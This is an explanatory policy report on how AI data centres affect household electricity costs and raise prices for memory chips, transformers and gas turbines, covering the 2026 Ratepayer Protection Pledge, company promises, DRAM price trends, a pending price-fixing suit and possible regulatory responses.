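Before Congress acted, the White House had relied on a voluntary agreement. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies guarantee that their data centres' energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs". To achieve this, they promise to:

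- "build, bring, or buy" the new generation and electricity they need;
- pay for all new power-delivery upgrades that serve their data centres;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power;
- invest in local communities and coordinate with grid operators.

The general guarantee is broad enough to cover higher market prices, but most of the specific promises are not. The promises to pay for upgrades and accept minimum charges cover dedicated equipment and stranded costs. Only new supply would hold down the market price, and the proclamation sets no date for it. Data centres that open before their power plants could raise that price, even if the companies pay for every upgrade.

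The pledge's wording is also unclear about what counts as new. Only a quarter of the power in Google's October deal with Constellation is new supply. Google could reasonably argue that it is also building or buying other plants, but the pledge includes no method for adding up the supply from different projects.

In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), a supporter argues that the pledge will lower prices because companies will pay for grid upgrades and sell spare power back. That could happen if they build more capacity than they use at the peak. But energy experts told Politico that the pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from all the price increases data centres cause, according to E&E News' *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*.

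The proclamation provides no way to enforce the pledge. Its two operative clauses declare the pledge to be national policy and record that seven companies accepted it. It sets no penalties or reporting requirements and puts no agency in charge. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, a law firm's summary, describes the pledge as a voluntary industry commitment in place of a new statutory mandate.

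A commission can make the promises legally binding by writing them into a tariff or contract. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy of Data Center Power* suggests that commissions may also judge proposed rates against the pledge, even for developers that did not sign it. A company that has told the president it will pay for unused power would find it awkward to argue in a rate case that a minimum charge is unreasonable.

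### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft and Anthropic had made their own promises a few weeks earlier. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities and commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, including new infrastructure, and that it would not ask local governments for lower property taxes. In February Anthropic, which was not among the seven signatories, promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly charges. It also promised to help bring new power plants online. Until they were running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raised prices and cover the increase.

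Microsoft's promise follows the principle of cost causation, so the company keeps it by paying the full cost of serving its sites, even if the wholesale price still rises. Anthropic's promise goes further because it also covers the effect on prices. But Anthropic gave no formula for calculating that effect, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. The promise is less definite for computing capacity that Anthropic rents in existing data centres, where it said only that it was exploring further ways to address the effects.

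A signed contract, an entry in a utility's accounts or a credit on household bills would show that a company had paid. A little of this evidence is public, such as the customer payments that Mississippi's commission noted in 2025 and Amazon's agreement with AES Ohio. Both involve payments under contracts with utilities, so they show that companies will accept such terms, but they don't show that companies paid because of a public pledge.

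Microsoft's conduct is harder to interpret. It kept open an appeal against Virginia's direct assignment of transmission costs, but in Wisconsin it complained that agreements failed to protect ratepayers. A company can sincerely intend to pay the costs it causes and still object to a particular calculation, which is a good reason for someone else to decide what it owes.

### Promises or binding rules

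Defenders of pledges can point out that the signatories made their promises within weeks of the president's request, whereas FERC still has to implement the new federal law. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so a rich company loses little by paying in full, and it has a strong interest in avoiding local opposition to its next site. Pledges can also go beyond what a regulator could easily order, as Anthropic's promise on market prices does. If utilities are already adopting strict tariffs, a further statute may add little. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* calls the new tariffs essentially binding versions of the pledge.

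That last point supports binding rules at least as well, since the tariff is what makes the company pay. Customers will most need a pledge if demand for AI falls and a company abandons several sites, but the pledge is also least dependable then, because managers will be looking for costs to cut and no household can sue over a promise to the White House. Many data centres also belong to developers that rent the buildings to AI companies and have not signed the pledge. If only the seven signatories pay in full, these developers can undercut them, which gives the signatories a reason to want a law. Google and Microsoft both backed the House bill (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026, *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*).

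The industry's more serious objection is to rules that apply only to data centres. The House bill originally covered any large project, but the committee narrowed it in July. Technology companies have long argued that they should be treated like other large users. Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*, reports that the industry opposed late changes to the bill. Davidson and Portuondo note that the narrower wording could also lead to lawsuits.

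Economic reasoning supports the companies here. A 100 MW aluminium smelter that needs a new substation costs other customers as much as a data centre that needs the same one, and it leaves the same debt if it closes after four years. Exempting the smelter amounts to a subsidy. A legislature may want to subsidise it for the sake of jobs, but it could do so openly from the state budget instead of charging electricity customers.

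Data centres differ from most factories in that they account for nearly all the growth PJM expects, and their developers are more likely to make duplicate requests for power. But a rule can address these problems directly by covering every customer above a certain size, as Texas does, and requiring more security from those with weak credit or uncertain plans. Data centres would still pay most of the money under such a rule.

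## Why memory chips and electrical equipment have become dearer

Electricity rate rules do not cover the hardware that data centres buy. Makers of memory chips, transformers and gas turbines have long backlogs of orders, and their new factories take years to open.

### Three makers and one set of factories

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Their largest rival, the Chinese company CXMT, had 9.5% in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

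These companies make memory on silicon wafers, which they cut into chips. The same production lines make ordinary DRAM and HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). HBM needs more wafer per bit than ordinary DRAM, partly because its chips are larger and partly because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM needed about three times as much.

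Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers. Each yields three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM, and 10 of the wafers go to HBM. If the makers move another 10 wafers to HBM, the output changes as follows:

| | Ordinary memory | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wafers for HBM | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| 20 wafers for HBM | 240 | 20 | 260 |

AI buyers gain 10 units and everyone else loses 30, or 11% of the ordinary supply. If buyers cut their purchases by only 2% for every 10% increase in price, the price has to rise by about 75% to bring demand down to the smaller supply.

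HBM explains less of the 2026 price rise than this example suggests, because cloud companies have also been buying a lot of ordinary memory. As they moved from training AI models to running them for customers, they ordered more general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025) forecast that DDR5, the current standard type, would become more profitable than the main kind of HBM. After that, chip makers had less reason to move wafers to HBM, but laptop makers were still competing with cloud companies for ordinary DRAM.

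### Prices since late 2025

Manufacturers and large customers negotiate contract prices every month or quarter. Traders and smaller buyers pay spot prices, which change daily. TrendForce's figures for the contract price of ordinary DRAM show how badly forecasters underestimated the shortage at first:

| Quarter | Forecast change on the previous quarter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, later 18–23% | 45–50% |
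| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, later 90–95% | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | Revenue up 59.5% on slightly higher shipments |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% (October estimate) |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | Quarter not over |

TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports the outcome for late 2025. The firm first forecast the following quarter in *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026), and replaced that forecast four weeks later with *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) then reported an even larger rise.

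If the forecast for the second quarter was right, ordinary DRAM cost 5.0 to 5.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports supporting figures from another research firm, Counterpoint. DRAM revenue rose by 369% over the same period while shipments rose by about 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. That average includes HBM, whose price has risen much less.

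A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost about $52 under bulk contracts in October 2026. This was more than twice the price at the end of 2025 and the tenth monthly record in a row (Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026)). An older 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $27.50, up from $2.90 in June 2016, when TrendForce began tracking it (Eastmoney's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026)). In November the contract price of PC memory set another record but rose more slowly, and the price of the flash storage in memory cards fell for the first time in 23 months (Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026)).

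DDR5 spot prices were still rising in July, but by 20 November Edaily's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) reported that spot prices were falling while contract prices rose. This may mean that the shortage is easing, or only that small buyers have run out of money before the cloud companies have.

TrendForce expects contract prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two (EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026)). Edaily reports a forecast that average prices at Samsung and SK Hynix will be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. This is consistent with TrendForce's forecast, because prices rose so much during 2026 that the 2027 average would be about 27% higher even if prices stayed at their level in the fourth quarter of 2026.

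### Laptops, phones and consoles

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of the $52 chips, which together cost $416, at least $208 more than at the end of 2025. Passing on only that increase would add about 21% to the price of a $1,000 laptop, and a manufacturer that kept its percentage margin would raise the price further. The effect is greatest on cheap devices, because memory is a larger part of their cost.

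Manufacturers' announcements are in the same range. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20% going into 2026 and that Lenovo planned to raise laptop prices. Apple avoided increases until June, when its chief executive, Tim Cook, said "the situation has become unsustainable". Microsoft has also blamed memory for higher prices on its consumer products. The telecoms company Ericsson says its base stations cost more to make, so some of the increase may eventually reach phone bills.

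The full effect takes time to reach shops because manufacturers first use up the memory they bought at older prices. In July, TrendForce expected retail laptop prices to rise generally and said phone makers were likely to raise theirs that quarter (*AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026). Some of the increase doesn't show on the price tag, because PC brands have been putting smaller storage drives in mainstream models (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Official price indices try to count this as a price rise.

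Manufacturers cannot pass all of their higher memory costs on to buyers. TrendForce thinks PC and phone makers are close to the limit of what they can absorb, and it links weaker laptop sales to memory costs. The retailer Best Buy, however, told investors that customers were still buying. Both can be true for a while, because people whose laptops have broken will pay the higher price, while others can wait another year.

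### How much memory data centres take

CSIS reports estimates that data centres will use 50 to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026, but does not explain how the estimates were made. The share depends on whether chips are measured by wafers, bits or revenue. In the wafer example, HBM takes 20% of the wafers but provides only 8% of the bits, and its share of revenue would differ from both.

Spending figures allow a rough check. The consulting firm Deloitte expects the largest cloud companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026 and cites an estimate that about 30% of their data-centre spending goes on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of large cloud companies' investment. On $1 trillion of investment, these shares come to $300 billion and $470 billion. TrendForce forecasts reported in Kwon's *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026) imply total DRAM and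 flash memory sales of about $1 trillion in 2026, so the largest cloud companies account for roughly 30 to 47% of them. Smaller cloud companies, banks and governments also buy servers, so a total of around half looks reasonable, while 70% looks high, at least as a share of revenue.

Buyers of DRAM paid about $150 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier for almost the same amount of memory. If data centres bought 50 to 70% of it and all buyers faced similar price increases, other buyers paid an extra $45 billion to $75 billion that quarter. That is many times the $6.3 billion a year that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centres in the latest capacity auction, though the extra memory cost is spread across buyers worldwide.

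Nearly all of the rise in memory prices is profit for the memory makers, since output has hardly changed. The rise is therefore mostly a pecuniary externality. Cloud companies pay a market price for memory, so nobody subsidises their purchases in the way households can subsidise data centres' electricity under average-cost rates.

Cloud companies may, however, pay less for memory than other buyers. Several American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements that limit price increases (TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026)), and price ceilings now cover nearly half of the volume that memory makers sell. Other buyers have to compete for the rest. They could in principle have signed similar agreements, but a small router maker can't promise to buy the same amount of memory for years ahead.

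### Other causes of the shortage

Nobody can rerun the memory market without data centres, as the market monitor does with PJM's auction, so the causes are harder to separate.

The best evidence that AI is the main cause is that memory prices kept rising in 2026 while laptop and phone sales slowed. Prices normally rise this fast only when those sales are strong. TrendForce also identifies additional server-memory orders from North American cloud companies as the main reason for the third-quarter increase.

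The industry had also built too little. In 2023 a glut forced memory makers to sell at a loss, and all three large companies cut production and investment. Deloitte says a memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring to full production, so one started in 2023 could have been adding supply at some point between 2026 and 2028. The cuts made the shortage worse, but they would have mattered much less without the jump in AI demand.

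Some makers may still be holding back supply, and some buyers accuse the makers of collusion. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, which is hard to reconcile with those cuts. The two forecasts could both be right if the cuts affect only certain customers or older products. It matters whether makers are withholding supply to raise the price, because doing so causes real waste.

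Manufacturers retire older types of memory as they move to better processes, and the profits from server memory have given them a reason to do so faster. Contract prices for DDR3, a type introduced in 2007, rose by as much as 100% in the second quarter of 2026, and its spot price reached seven times its level a year before (TechNews' *缺貨加劇 DRAM 舊世代品價格飆漲、最高翻倍* (2026)). Smaller Taiwanese companies have taken over many of the orders but can't replace all the lost output. Car makers are particularly exposed because they need a long time to test and approve a different chip.

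Buyers who fear a shortage also make it worse. *Memory prices rebound as supply tightens, with global buyers facing higher costs* (Han, 2026) reports that early stockpiling helped push prices up in June. In October, PC makers were still buying heavily because they expected little supply in 2027. Bringing purchases forward could make prices fall faster later. Some Chinese cloud companies have already cut their 2027 orders, partly because they have too much stock, but North American companies quickly bought the DRAM they gave up.

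Tariffs explain little of the rise. They can raise the price of an imported laptop in the United States, but Chinese buyers have also faced record memory prices, and some are postponing purchases (Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026)).

### When new memory factories will open

Memory makers have little room for more machines, so for now they mostly increase output by fitting more bits on each wafer. CSIS reports that two Micron plants under construction in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, and that SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new plants in South Korea. Deloitte doesn't expect the industry's new supply until 2029 or 2030. These dates differ partly because a new factory takes time to reach full output.

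CXMT has grown faster, with revenue almost doubling between the first and second quarters of 2026 and market share rising from 7.6% to 9.5%. Much of that revenue growth came from higher prices, but the rising share suggests that CXMT also sold more memory relative to its competitors, at least to customers who are free to buy from it.

The chief executive of SK Hynix has said that demand will outpace supply by 2030 even with new factories. Intel's chief executive expects no relief until 2028. SK Hynix benefits if its customers expect a long shortage, because they will sign longer contracts at higher prices. It also has a reason not to build too much, because it lost money in the last glut. High prices are attracting investment, but too slowly to help anyone who needs a laptop in the next year or two.

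### Transformers and gas turbines

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and every substation needs them. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a large power transformer took an average of 128 weeks to arrive and cost 77% more than in 2019. Data centres add to demand through their own substations and the network upgrades they require. The shortage began before the AI construction boom, however. Delivery times were already lengthening in 2021 and 2022, as utilities replaced ageing equipment and connected wind and solar farms while steel and copper became more expensive.

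Data centres probably account for more of the pressure on turbine supply, because many developers want their own gas plants. An efficient plant can now take five years or more to deliver. But turbine makers sell worldwide, including to countries that are replacing coal plants or meeting growing demand for air conditioning, so data centres' share of turbine demand is smaller than PJM's forecasts alone would suggest.

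Manufacturers are expanding. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it would double its turbine capacity within two years. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million factory in Virginia for large transformers, due to open in 2028. But turbine companies, like memory makers, are wary of building too much, because their orders collapsed after an American boom in gas plants around 2000. They would be more willing to expand if data-centre developers paid large deposits, which would also discourage developers from reserving turbines they may never use.

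### How equipment prices reach electricity bills

Current estimates for PJM's territory put the cost of an efficient gas plant at about $3,000 per kilowatt, compared with roughly $1,275, the middle of the older range. A utility that builds a 1,000-megawatt plant therefore adds about $1.7 billion more to its rate base than it would have at the older cost. Turbines account for only part of the increase, since labour and other equipment have also become more expensive.

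With the 7% return and 40-year life used earlier, the increase adds about $164 million to the revenue requirement in the first full year. If the utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that is 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $98 a year for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. About $121 million of the $164 million is the utility's return on the extra cost, so it has less reason than most buyers to bargain hard or wait for a lower price.

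Higher transformer prices raise bills more slowly. Suppose the same utility used to spend $100 million a year on transformers and now pays 77% more. The extra $77 million adds only about $7 million to customers' bills in its first full year, but the utility makes similar purchases every year. After ten years, annual bills are about $67 million higher in total, or a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

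A large-load tariff can make a data centre pay the higher price of the equipment that serves it. But it can't protect households from the higher price the utility also pays when it replaces an old plant or a worn-out transformer that serves them. Utilities pay these higher prices even in states with no data centres.

Higher prices for electrical equipment can affect electricity customers long after the shortage ends. A utility that bought a turbine when prices were at their peak will still be charging its customers for it in the 2060s, whereas the price of a new laptop can fall within months if memory becomes cheap again in 2029.

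## What regulators could do about hardware prices

A utility commission can lower household bills by moving costs to another class of customer, because it sets the utility's prices and the utility has to serve everyone in its territory. The memory chip makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, however, choose their own prices and customers, and they have no common pool of costs for a regulator to divide.

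AI data centres affect other hardware buyers mostly by raising prices, which calls for correction only if something else is wrong with the market. Sellers could be colluding, or a large buyer could be trying to deprive its rivals of supply, and antitrust law covers both. If everyone has behaved lawfully, a government that still wants to help ordinary buyers has to ration memory, increase the supply or impose a tax.

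### The cartel of 1999 to 2002

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output. The agreement itself is the offence, regardless of the price.

Memory makers have broken this law before. According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), Samsung and its competitors discussed what to charge six large computer makers, including Dell, Apple and IBM. They then quoted the agreed prices and exchanged sales figures to check that everyone was charging them. Hynix, now SK Hynix, was fined $185 million and Infineon $160 million. Four Infineon executives went to prison for four to six months.

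Micron avoided criminal charges by cooperating with the investigation, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006), but one of its sales managers pleaded guilty to obstructing it. Total fines passed $730 million, about 0.5% of the extra $150 billion that DRAM buyers paid in one quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. A fine for a cartel today could be much larger, because federal law lets courts set it at up to twice the cartel's gain.

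### Why parallel cuts are not enough

A later lawsuit accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case. It is legal for a few large companies to watch one another and cut output at about the same time, as long as they have not agreed to do so. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. According to Morrison & Foerster's *This Week at the Ninth*, the court accepted that the old convictions supported the plaintiffs' theory but found that their allegations did not suggest "anything more than conscious parallelism".

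A rough calculation supports the court's caution. If buyers cut their purchases by 2% for every 10% increase in price, as in the earlier wafer example, 1% more memory on the market lowers the price by about 5%. A company with a third of the market can add that 1% by raising its own output by 3%. It sells 3% more at a price 5% lower, so its revenue falls by about 2%. The company therefore has a good reason not to raise output, even if it has never spoken to its competitors.

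A company with 5% of the market that expands by the same 3% barely changes the price, and its revenue rises by about 2%. This is consistent with the faster growth of the Chinese maker CXMT. When the large companies hold back production, some buyers go without memory that they value at more than it costs to make. This is wasteful, but it doesn't break American law unless the companies agreed with each other to do it.

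### The suit of June 2026

In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses sued the same three companies. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the companies kept cutting the supply of ordinary DRAM "contrary to all economic and business logic". Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that the companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of the one that had failed. The main difference, according to James's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (2026), is that the plaintiffs now cite the shift to HBM as evidence of an agreement.

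On 14 November Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court in northern California, let the case proceed. She did not accept everything in it. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports how she treated each allegation:

| Allegation | Does it suggest an agreement? | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Not by itself | HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
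| They stopped making DDR3 | No | Micron kept making it |
| They locked in long HBM contracts, and two refused such contracts to large buyers of ordinary DRAM | Yes, with other evidence | A company acting alone would be unlikely to do this at record prices |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new factories | Yes, with other evidence | Decisions about capacity are hard to reverse |
| All three decided within one quarter to drop mainstream DDR4 | Yes, with other evidence | Customers still used it widely |
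| All three began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | Strongly | The AI boom had begun years earlier, so it did not explain the timing |
| They met at trade conferences | Not relied on | The 2022 ruling leaves such meetings almost no weight without details of what was exchanged |

At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that the companies colluded. The questionnaires look like the most promising evidence, because high demand does not explain why three competitors would use nearly the same wording. There may be an innocent explanation, since a seller short of chips has reason to ask what each customer will do with them, and a customer could have shown one company's form to another.

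The evidence about factories is weaker. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' argument that in a competitive market at least one company would have expanded. The calculation above suggests that a large company might not, at least in the short run. All three also sold at a loss in 2023, which is another possible reason not to expand. The plaintiffs' argument gets stronger over several years, because a company that refuses to build may lose its customers to one that does.

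The plaintiffs bought computers and other devices, not chips directly from the makers. Since a 1977 Supreme Court decision, indirect buyers have generally been unable to win damages under federal antitrust law, so any damages would come from claims under the laws of five states. The companies' formal answers are due on 7 December, and the first case conference is on 12 January 2027. The Justice Department announced Samsung's plea more than three years after the earlier cartel ended. If this case takes as long, it may compensate buyers and discourage future cartels, but it won't make laptops cheaper during the shortage.

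### Unfair prices in other countries' laws

Unlike American competition law, European, Chinese and South Korean laws also prohibit a dominant company from charging an unfair price. Chinese and South Korean laws generally presume dominance where three companies together hold at least 75% of a market. The three memory makers together earn well over 75% of world DRAM revenue, though a regulator would have to measure their shares in its own market.

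The regulator would also have to decide what a fair price is. Comparing the price with the cost of production in 2026 would make almost any recent price look unfair, while averaging over the whole cycle would include the losses of 2023. China's competition authority has shown some willingness to look into prices. It opened an investigation of the same three companies in 2018, after an earlier rise. South Korea has less reason to act, because foreign buyers pay most of the higher price and much of the profit goes to two Korean companies.

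### Buying too much

AI companies' agreements with memory makers raise the possibility that a buyer could break the law by taking too much of the supply. In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project (Reuters, *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply*, 2025). Tom's Hardware put OpenAI's potential demand at up to 900,000 wafers a month, around 40% of world DRAM output.

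Capital Brief describes the same 900,000 wafers as a target that the two makers planned to reach by increasing production. World capacity was about 2.07 million wafers a month in 2025. If OpenAI took 900,000 of those, everyone else would have 43% less, but they would lose none if the makers supplied OpenAI entirely from new capacity. A letter of intent usually commits neither side to a purchase, but it can frighten other buyers into ordering early.

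American law sets a high bar for this kind of claim. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc* (2007). Weyerhaeuser's sawmills bought about 65% of the alder logs for sale in the Pacific Northwest. A smaller mill, Ross-Simmons, went out of business and accused Weyerhaeuser of bidding up the price of logs to destroy it. A jury agreed, and the award came to about $79 million after the court tripled it. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the judgment, because Ross-Simmons had not shown two things:

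- The high bids raised the buyer's costs so far that it was selling its own product at a loss.
- The buyer had a "dangerous probability" of recovering that loss later, by using its power as the dominant buyer to force the price of logs back down.

The Court applied the same test to a company that buys more of an input than it needs, reasoning that companies have many honest reasons to bid high, such as a production process that needs a lot of the input or a fear of future shortages. Both reasons apply fairly well to AI companies in 2025.

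A claim against OpenAI's agreements would probably fail on both points. An AI company may lose money overall, but a plaintiff would have to show that the loss came from bidding for memory rather than from research or free services. OpenAI would then have to drive other buyers out of the market and push the price of memory down. Those buyers include Google, Amazon and Apple, which can easily afford to stay.

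In a footnote, the Court described another way to recover the loss. If a company competes with the same rivals for both the input and the final customers, it can raise its own prices after driving them out. A small AI company that had to close for lack of memory might be able to use this argument, but a laptop maker couldn't, because it does not compete with OpenAI for customers.

Long supply contracts can also be illegal under Section 1 if they shut competitors out of too much of the market for too long. Courts weigh that harm against the contract's benefits, and paying for a new factory is an obvious benefit. So far such contracts have created more legal risk for the sellers than for the buyers, since the HBM agreements are part of the evidence in the California case.

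### Emergency powers

The United States has no general federal law against price gouging. Many states have their own laws, but these mostly apply to essential goods during a declared emergency. California's generally limits increases to 10% above the earlier price and lets a seller pass on higher costs. A shop that charges more for a laptop because its memory costs more would have a good defence. The companies that earn the extra profit are several steps up the supply chain, and two of them are in another country.

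The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put certain orders ahead of others and allocate scarce materials. To control distribution in the ordinary civilian market, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship for civilian buyers. Memory for weapons or emergency communications could qualify, but memory for games consoles would not. A president who saw AI as a defence priority could also use the act to put data centres first.

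The act also prohibits hoarding materials the president has designated as scarce. Hoarding means holding more than a business reasonably needs, or stockpiling to resell above the market price. The ban could apply to a trader with a warehouse of chips, but is unlikely to apply to a cloud company that puts them straight into servers. The act does not authorise price controls without a further vote of Congress.

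Geography also limits these powers. CSIS says Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, and most of Samsung's and SK Hynix's production is in South Korea. Under its Chips Act of 2023, the European Union can require some factories to fill priority orders in a declared crisis, but the three main makers produce their DRAM elsewhere. South Korea has by far the most capacity under its jurisdiction, but it also has the least to gain from diverting memory to foreign laptop makers.

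American officials have come under pressure to take less formal steps. In 2026 nine trade associations asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to make sure that existing capacity also reaches companies serving consumers. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, worried about car makers, pressed the Commerce Department to put American demand first in its dealings with the three companies. Such persuasion may redirect some chips, but any that car makers gain will be lost to other buyers.

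### What a price cap would do

Suppose ordinary memory used to cost $10 a unit and the makers sold 270 units. After the shift to HBM in the earlier example, they make 240 and the price rises to $17.50. If a government then caps the price at $12, buyers will want about 260 units. Each wafer yields three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM, which sells for $45.

| | No cap | Cap, same production | Cap, five more wafers go to HBM |
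|---|---|---|---|
| Price of ordinary memory | $17.50 | $12 | $12 |
| Units made | 240 | 240 | 225 |
| Units buyers want at that price | 240 | 260 | 260 |
| Unmet demand | none | 20 | 35 |
| Makers' revenue from ordinary memory | $4,200 | $2,880 | $2,700 |

If production stays the same, the buyers who get memory save $1,320, and the makers lose the same amount. Other buyers want memory at $12 but can't find any. Because price no longer determines who gets the memory, a hospital that would have paid $30 may lose out to a gamer who would have paid $13. Cloud companies buy ordinary memory too, and makers would supply those with long contracts first, so part of the saving would go to the buyers whose demand caused the shortage.

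A price cap on ordinary memory would probably lead makers to produce less of it. Without the cap, they earn $52.50 from a wafer used for ordinary memory and $45 from one used for HBM. With the cap, they earn only $36 from the ordinary memory, so they have a reason to move more wafers to HBM, which would make the shortage worse. The government could cap HBM prices as well, but then it would be setting prices for most of the industry.

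Reserving a small part of the supply would do much less damage. If hospitals, car makers and network companies would have bought 20 units at the market price, selling them those units for $12 each costs the makers $110 instead of $1,320 and barely affects other buyers. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, because every company will describe its product as essential, and those that qualify can make $5.50 on each unit they resell.

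A cap also affects plans for new factories. In the example, it lowers revenue per unit by 31%. If the government removed the cap before a new plant opened in 2029, the plant's sales would not be capped, but its owner would have to consider whether the next shortage would bring another cap. PJM's capacity price cap has the same problem, but PJM covers one region with one auction, while a memory maker that faces a cap in one country can sell its chips in another.

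### Chinese memory

Apple has lobbied for permission to use some Chinese memory in products that are not sensitive, but there are legal and political obstacles. CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. CSIS reports that the Pentagon removed both in February 2026 and then put them back without explaining why. Separate export rules limit the American technology both companies can obtain. A law due to take effect in December 2027 will also stop federal agencies from buying products that contain their chips.

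Letting Apple buy from CXMT would not by itself increase the supply of memory. If CXMT already sells everything it makes, its current customers would have to buy from Samsung or SK Hynix instead, so Apple would gain but the world price would hardly change. The price would fall only if CXMT expanded. A 10% increase in its output would add about 1% to world supply and, on the assumption used earlier, lower the price by roughly 5%.

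The rules on exporting chipmaking equipment therefore probably matter more for prices than the rules on buying chips. Relaxing the export rules would strengthen a Chinese competitor in a technology the United States is trying to restrict, and few officials would accept that in return for cheaper laptops. A narrower proposal would allow Chinese memory only in products sold in China. This would still help buyers elsewhere a little if it encouraged CXMT to grow, because Apple would then need less memory from the other makers.

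A US tariff on imported memory would raise prices for American buyers during a shortage, because they import nearly all of their memory. The tariff might lead to new domestic factories, but only several years later.

### Factory subsidies

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise American chip factories. Micron received more than $6 billion of it for two plants in Idaho and one in New York, and SK Hynix is due to get more than $450 million. In South Korea, a 2025 law raised the tax credit for large companies' chip investments to 20%.

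Subsidies to memory makers would probably do little to lower current prices. These companies have plenty of money to invest but lack finished factories, and a subsidy does little to speed up construction. It has more influence on where a company builds than on how soon, which may still be a good reason to offer one.

In *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Tews asks whether the shift to AI memory fits the aims for which Congress provided the money, and proposes a formal inquiry into how the shortage affects car, defence, medical and electronics companies. An inquiry would be cheap, and it would be useful because the memory market has no equivalent of PJM's market monitor and outsiders know very little about how memory makers decide what to produce. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over such information without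 first accusing them of wrongdoing.

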